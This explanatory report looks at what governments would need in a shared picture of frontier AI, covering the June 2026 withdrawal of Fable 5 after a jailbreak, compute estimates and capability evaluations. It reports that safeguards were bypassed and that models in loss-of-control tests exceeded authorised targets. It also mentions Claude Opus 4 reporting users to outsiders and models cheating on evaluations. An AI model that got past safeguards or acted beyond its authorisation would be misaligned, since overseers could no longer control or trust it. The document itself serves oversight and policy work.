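# What governments would need to see in a shared, real-time picture of frontier AI development

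## What is a shared real-time picture of frontier AI, and which decisions would it serve?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A shared real-time picture would be one continuously updated set of indicators that several agencies or governments read and act on. An indicator is a measurement or reported event that could change a decision. No complete picture exists yet. Governments piece together what they know from voluntary company reports, pre-release tests of some models, press coverage and phone calls. On June 12, 2026, acting on such information, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the order on June 30.

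### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block most requests touching on cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace what followed to a June 11 call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials about something else. Jassy mentioned the finding, and the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

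A day later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government knew about Amazon's report, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. The government had also known the release date for some time. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice more than once and met no objection. Anthropic knew how its safeguards had performed in thousands of hours of testing, some of it alongside the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute,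 but it did not know what had alarmed officials. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The two sides also give different accounts of their conversations. Anthropic's source describes a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline, while an administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model.

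Officials and Anthropic disagreed most about how serious the bypass was. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. It also reports that all eight models the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single working exploit. This is the company's own evidence, and it had a great deal to lose. The comparison also addresses only part of the officials' concern. An official told Axios that the administration saw no national security threat in other models because none passed the bar set by Mythos. This suggests that officials were judging the bypass by the capabilities it could expose, not by what Amazon had so far obtained through it. Another source close to the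 government blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", a complaint about conduct that test results could not settle.

Earlier disputes had eroded much of the trust that might have helped resolve this. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a contract dispute. Anthropic had then added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties, to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos access. Yet Fortune (2026) relayed a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson that the White House had never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

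Rebecca Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went because they had no shared factual basis. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blames missing procedures, tangled law and barriers to sharing information. Companies understand what their models do, and intelligence agencies know who is trying to misuse them and how, but they have no standing classified channel for sharing this knowledge. Under export control law, a company that passes on a sensitive weapons-related finding can also face penalties, so it may decide it is safer to say nothing. Hersman proposes a new centre for exchanging threat information, one of several competing ideas for a body that could run a shared picture.

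Anthropic also conceded that neither developers nor governments had an agreed way to grade a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Even with such scores, officials might still have pulled the models on June 12. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. But officials and Anthropic would already have had the facts about the bypass, and would have argued about how much risk to accept.

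The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in the settlement to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

### Some basic terms

Developers train a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, against huge amounts of data until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips, so a developer has to divide its chips between them. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, called FLOPs. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.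 For example, testers might give it software with known flaws and count how many it finds.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release and sometimes without one. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks its limits, and a near miss is an event in which it nearly does. The Amazon finding was at most a near miss, because testers got past a safeguard but Anthropic had heard of no resulting harm.

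Definitions of "frontier" AI differ. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets the threshold at training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued on June 2, 2026, uses cyber capabilities instead. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking these capabilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A FLOP threshold is easy to state, and developers can work out in advance whether they will cross it, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold is closer to what worries officials, but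 outsiders cannot see where it lies if it stays classified.

### Where the idea comes from

The engineer Mica Endsley developed the standard account of situational awareness in the 1980s and 1990s for pilots and other operators of fast-moving systems. Endsley divided it into three levels. A pilot first perceives the relevant facts, such as altitude, fuel and another aircraft on the radar. The pilot then understands what they mean together, for instance that the other aircraft is on a converging course, and finally projects what will happen shortly if nobody acts. Endsley treated the decision as separate, because someone who assesses a situation perfectly can still choose badly.

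In June 2026 the US government reached the first level quickly. Senior officials knew within a day of Jassy's call that a bypass existed. The government went wrong at the second level, because understanding the bypass required knowing whether weaker, freely available models could do the same. Officials had little basis for projecting how attackers might use the bypass over the following weeks.

The military version of a shared picture is the common operating picture, which US doctrine describes as a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command. Because the display is identical, commanders can debate what to do without first arguing about where the troops are. Frontier AI fits this approach poorly in two respects. Military units report their positions because they are ordered to, while AI developers are private firms with commercial and legal reasons to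 withhold information. A unit's position is also a fairly plain fact, whereas a model's measured ability depends partly on how hard the testers tried to bring it out.

In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the idea to AI policy. Its paper *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argues that the US government needs situational awareness, the agility to change policy quickly and the capacity to respond to incidents. It treats awareness as the foundation for the other two, because officials cannot prepare for a threat they don't know about. Many of the most useful responses, such as hardening power grids or strengthening biodefence, lie outside AI and take time to build. A typical federal rule also takes two to three years from proposal to implementation. The paper notes that the length of software task AI models could complete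 nearly tripled in the 180 days between a January 2025 executive order and the AI Action Plan it commissioned.

They do not claim that awareness is enough, and the sequence is not strict, because lessons from incidents feed back into awareness and better policy can improve the flow of information. They worried mostly about a government that sees too little and acts too late, whereas in June 2026 the government acted within a day on very little information. The episode still supports the priority they give to awareness, since acting quickly without it led to an order that officials partly reversed after two weeks.

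### Shared between whom

"Shared" can mean that agencies of one government see the same information. Egan and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission, which concluded that the government had the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks, but that it was scattered across agencies. The Anthropic affair involved the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the White House and the National Security Agency. US government testers had also worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

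A shared picture can also mean one shared between a government and AI companies. Information has to flow both ways, since a developer designing safeguards against biological weapons needs to know what real attackers are attempting. The flow to government was largely voluntary when Egan and colleagues wrote, and candid companies risked criticism. Anthropic was criticised after disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders, although tests then found similar behaviour in rival models.

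Sharing between states is the hardest kind. Allies had some part in the June events through Britain's testing of the safeguards, then lost access to the models along with everyone else. Hersman thinks a fully joint international body would take too long to negotiate. She prefers a network of national bodies, starting with the existing link between Britain's institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). With rivals such as China, a shared picture would at most cover a few facts that both governments need to avoid misreading each other.

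### The decisions

Governments already review model releases. The June 2 order set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer their most capable models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A reviewer has to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold and what attackers can already do without it. Safeguards offer little protection on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, run it and remove the safeguards. Nobody can recall the model after its release.

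Warning defenders is a separate decision with its own deadline. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, write that a few weeks' notice may have been enough for software makers such as Mozilla to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer, so a warning about biological capabilities would have to come well before a release, perhaps while the model was still in training. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry about what happens if a company sees such a capability and no rule requires it to tell anyone.

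A government might also restrict or pause work inside a company. A model can do harm, or speed up the building of its successor, while only the developer's staff use it, and release reviews don't cover that period. Frontier developers have suggested a coordinated slowdown but admit that none of them could bring it about alone. A coordinated slowdown would depend on each participant seeing that the others had slowed too.

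Export controls on chips take effect over months and years. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that if compute becomes scarce just when armed forces and intelligence services come to depend on AI, the decisions that matter will have been made long before, when the chips were exported. In June 2026, export controls were also placed on access to a model, and these took effect within hours.

The last decision is whether to call a rival government. Egan and colleagues recommend working with adversaries on practices for responding to AI incidents in real time, but this decision is the least developed of the five. A leader weighing a call would want to know whether the event was an accident or an attack, whose model was involved and whether it was still running.

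An indicator belongs in the picture only if some value of it would change one of these five decisions. Decision analysts likewise treat a measurement as worthless if no result would change the choice. Whether weaker models could repeat the Amazon exploit clearly belongs, because if none could, the case for pulling Fable 5 would be strong, and if all could, a patch might be enough. Anthropic's valuation, $965 billion at its latest funding round, would not change any of the decisions.

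The rule also allows information that nobody reports today. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever reaches them and developers escape scrutiny for whatever they conceal. Fable 5 came to officials' attention because an investor in its developer had a call booked with the White House. A picture built only from data already available would repeat that mistake, so it has to start from the decisions and show what information is missing. If a developer leaves the entry for how it uses an unreleased model blank, officials may have reason to ask questions before approving the next release.

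## How much computing power do developers have, and what do they use it for?

Outsiders can measure compute better than any other part of frontier AI, but the term covers three quantities. The stock of chips a developer can use limits how large a model it could train and how many customers it could serve. The size of a training run, measured in FLOP, roughly predicts how capable the finished model will be. The division of compute among uses indicates how much effort the developer puts into its next models compared with serving its current ones. Outsiders can estimate the stock to within a factor of about two. They know very little about the size of recent frontier training runs, and they learn about the division mostly when a company prepares to sell shares.

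### The stock of chips

AI chips vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For example, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

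Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The sales estimates are based on company revenue, analysts and press reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

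It is harder to work out who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google and Meta divide their own between frontier AI and other businesses such as cloud rental and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
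| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence behind it, because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, divides the power by what each type of chip draws when installed in a server, and converts the chips to H100-equivalents. It also allows for a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3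 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker and comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations for the difference, including cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year. Some physical evidence comes from a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

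Analysts find large AI data centres through satellite images and building permits. By September 2026 this tracking covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Satellite images cannot show who is using a site. In 2026, for example, SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of its older Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a change that would not appear in such images. Coverage of China is thinner. Epoch AI's estimates by developer started with American companies only, although its analysts have measured individual Chinese sites, including Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

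The delay in publishing these figures may matter more than their error ranges. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years. At that pace, it would have been about two and a half times larger by the time the estimates came out.

### The size of a training run

The FLOP used in a training run is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times utilisation, times the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training.

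Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% utilisation. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

1. At peak speed, the chips together perform 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
2. At 30% utilisation, they perform 2.97 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
3. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the run totals about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

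The run would pass 10^26 FLOP on its 39th day. It would need only about 6% of the compute that OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025.

An outsider who knew the chips and the dates exactly could still estimate the total computation badly. At 15% utilisation the total falls to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, the chip's peak speed doubles, and so does the total at the same utilisation. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. At 10%, the same chips would perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days, which is under the American threshold.

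Outsiders seldom know which chips a training run used or when it took place. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but other developers may well have used more without saying so. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half the models in the *Our World in Data* chart of training compute have no estimate, and that most of those are frontier models. Developers have not published a figure for any of the leading models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but data on closed models since early 2025 are sparse.

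### Legal thresholds and Executive Order 14110

A FLOP threshold is easy to calculate in advance. It also guards against unknown risks, since more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception.

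The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Companies training a model above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's parameters from theft and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a peak of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the peak of the 100,000 H100s in the example above.

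In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this a quarterly report that would also cover activity planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

No general federal duty to report training runs or clusters has replaced it. The June 2026 order is voluntary and has no FLOP threshold. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which includes later fine-tuning, but the state uses it to decide which developers its safety rules cover. A federal official who wants to know where the largest clusters are, or what is being trained on them, has to rely on intelligence, public estimates or what companies choose to disclose.

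A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It had already identified 33 models above the EU's lower threshold. A regulator that never raises its threshold will spend more and more of its time on models well behind the frontier, but raising it is risky if smaller training runs are producing more capable models.

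### How developers divide their compute

The training runs that produce released models use a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that final training runs took 9.6% of it. The rest went on experiments, models that OpenAI never released, and generating artificial training data. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

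A government that watched only large training runs would miss most of the work, as well as changes in how developers divide computing power between research and serving customers. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took the larger share the year before.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of the money went on R&D, and the company estimates that less than a third went on serving customers. This is better evidence than outside modelling because securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. But the R&D figure combines safety research with work on stronger models. The figures were also four months old when they became public. Anthropic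 spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### A proposed disclosure every two weeks

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed much more frequent and detailed reporting of compute use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) calls for frontier developers to slow down by moving compute out of research that makes models more capable. Rivals would need to see that a company had done this, and regular disclosure of how it allocates its compute would let them.

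The developer would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip type, the time window and the number of chip-hours. An entry for a research job would also list its owner, its code and datasets, any other jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent, if any, that launched it. For inference, the entry would show which account made the request, which model answered, how much text the model processed and whether any of that text would later be used in training. The log would also keep transcripts, except for customers whose contracts forbid storing their data. An entry for a monitoring job would link to the work the job was checking.

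The developer would then convert chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The total depends heavily on the ratio chosen for each chip. Dean and Larsen's sample log includes a research job of 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53, it would count as about 243,000 H100-hours, while the same number of hours on Amazon's Trainium2 would count as about 63,000. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios.

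AI classifiers and human reviewers would then decide whether each job contributes to capabilities, meaning more powerful models. Algorithm experiments, training data preparation and training itself would all count, as would the internal coding agents that help with them. A project that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute outside the category. The developer would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, such as spare chips and newly delivered racks.

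Their example, which is illustrative and describes no real company, shows the result before and after a slowdown:

| Use | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
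| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds back into training counts towards capabilities, which brings the total to 66% in the first case and 20% in the second.

Finally, the company would publish a statement, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. The statement would give the percentages, explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked, so that readers could judge whether a big "safety" project looked like something else. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the statement in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial filings or a regulation with real penalties.

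Percentages alone could mislead. If a developer cut the share of its compute used for capabilities from 64% to 20% while its fleet grew fourfold, it would be using 25% more compute on capabilities than before. A government would need the total number of H100-equivalents alongside the shares, and some assurance that no chips had been left out. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that unmonitored chips could also undermine rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company could break a promise to wait before using a new model internally by running it on those chips.

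Lifland also argues that delaying training runs is not enough if research continues at full speed, because a company could save up better methods and apply them all when the delay ends. That makes the capabilities line in the disclosure more useful than a list of large runs. The proposal is still rough. When Larsen and Dean (2026) posted it on their group's blog, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail". Companies would also have to reveal how they divide their chips, which competitors would want to know.

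### What compute figures leave out

Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same compute, and Barnett (2025) treats them as a second route to progress alongside spending more. The effect appears to be large. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chip performance per dollar has improved by only about 49% a year, so cheaper hardware explains a small part of that fall. If the same holds for training, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today could be much stronger than one trained with the same compute in 2025.

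Ritchie explains that forecasts depend on how much progress comes from compute and how much from know-how. New chip factories, data centres and power lines take years to build, which limits progress that depends on compute. Progress that comes from know-how has far fewer limits and could speed up sharply. Published training figures would help researchers tell which kind of progress they are seeing.

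A developer can also save compute by training on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models in this way. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company copying what works would need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its research budget. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but it drops to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's 12.3% does not fit. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error ranges.

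Some developers with small compute budgets are not far behind the leaders. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to mid-2025, against OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. By October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A government official who ranked companies by compute would have placed Z.ai much further back.

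Heavy inference is a particular problem for training thresholds. A model can often do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, so its ability depends partly on how much compute its user gives it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in this kind of use could undermine rules based on training compute. H100-equivalents also understate the growth in inference, because they count only operations, while running AI agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. By a measure that includes these, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity alone. Growing inference use by a developer's own staff may also be a sign that AI systems are taking over research.

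### Should compute be the leading indicator?

Tracking compute gives governments earlier warning than capability tests, because testers can evaluate a model only once some version of it exists. A data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and anyone with satellite images can follow the work. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre. Chips can also be counted, and few companies make them. Five cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government can learn something about a rival's chips without the rival's cooperation, but it can rarely do the same for the rival's models.

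The main argument against relying on compute figures is that the link between compute and danger is weak at each step. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to products such as social media recommendation systems. A country's total compute is therefore a poor guide to its frontier models. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability, and FLOP counts don't measure a model's safeguards. In June 2026, officials could not have learned from any compute figure whether weaker models could repeat the Fable 5 exploit.

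How useful compute figures are depends on the decision a government faces. For chip export controls, even estimates that are off by a factor of two are valuable, because the gaps between countries can be far larger. For model releases, a FLOP threshold can identify which models to test but shouldn't decide the outcome of the review. For a pause or slowdown inside a company, the most important figure is how the company divides its compute between research and customers, which is also the hardest for outsiders to estimate. A developer can switch chips from customers to research without buying more or constructing a building, so a government would need the figures from the developer itself.

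## What can the most capable models do, and how would a sudden jump show?

The best public models can finish software tasks that take an expert about a working week. In tests they can also attack a small simulated company network from start to finish. They still do worse than people on work that depends on judgement. Officials can't learn any of this from compute figures, so a shared picture also needs evaluation results and the conditions under which the tests were run. The strongest models now pass so many of the tests that evaluators have trouble telling a normal improvement from a sudden jump.

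### What a test result has to record

An evaluation score is hard to use without knowing exactly which model produced it, because developers often keep training a model after outside testers have seen it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. Each entry in the shared picture should therefore name the checkpoint. It should also state whether the developer has released the model, uses it only internally or is still training it, because officials can still delay an unreleased model.

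The entry also needs to list the tools and effort testers allowed. A model works through a long task inside a "scaffold", software that runs the model's commands and feeds back the results. Testers limit effort by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard cyber tests and up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks. It thinks recent models would probably do better with more tokens.

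OpenAI switched off GPT-6 Astra's production safeguards when it tested the model on cyberattacks. The results show what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards. Governments also need results from tests with safeguards on, to see what an ordinary user could get from the model. The dispute over Fable 5 was about how easily someone could go from that ordinary access to getting past the safeguards, so the shared picture should include both.

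A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the measurement is. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged this in line with the earlier trend. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. A good entry would include this, because readers need to know whether the developer could have removed a finding.

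The last item is the human baseline, for which AISI timed experts on over a third of its standard cyber tasks and used expert estimates, which could be too high or too low, for the rest. Evaluators have begun to agree on what to publish. METR (2025) contributed to two standards: STREAM, which at that point covered tests for chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluators.

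### Who tests for what

Developers do much of the testing themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies on the risks they watch for. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, eleven cover cyberattacks and six cover the automation of AI research. Only Naver, Google DeepMind and xAI list loss of control or misalignment, where a model escapes human direction or pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Seven of the twelve promise to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

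Cyber tests range from short puzzles to long attacks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. In 2025 a model first completed an expert-level task, which the UK government describes as needing up to ten years of experience. AISI's "cyber ranges" are harder. One, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in which the testers give the model initial access and nobody defends the network. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Mythos checkpoint also completed the other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

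OpenAI's tests on Astra focus on one step of an attack, turning a known software flaw into a working exploit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%.

Biological and chemical tests are meant to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone. In an uplift trial, testers compare the work of people who have access to the model with the work of people who don't. Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. DIGIT reports that AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do.

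Developers measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI's policy measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. A model could cross either threshold and still add nothing to what people can already get from rival models. A release decision depends on the comparison with rival models, as the Fable 5 case showed, so the shared picture would need a second baseline of models already available, which testers update as new ones come out.

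Tests for loss of control give a model a chance to break a rule. In one that OpenAI built after a real incident, testers give a model a difficult or impossible task and record whether it goes beyond the target they authorised. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Other agencies are responsible for the classified cyber benchmarks under the June 2026 order. METR focuses on autonomy, and its measurements are the best-known evidence of how fast AI is improving.

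### How long a task can a model finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task. Next, METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

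p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. If k is 0.7, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon drops to about a seventh of h.

A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole fitted curve. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

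A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

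Each METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some models. In May 2026, its public page had no measurement for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A shared picture that relied only on METR would be missing some frontier models.

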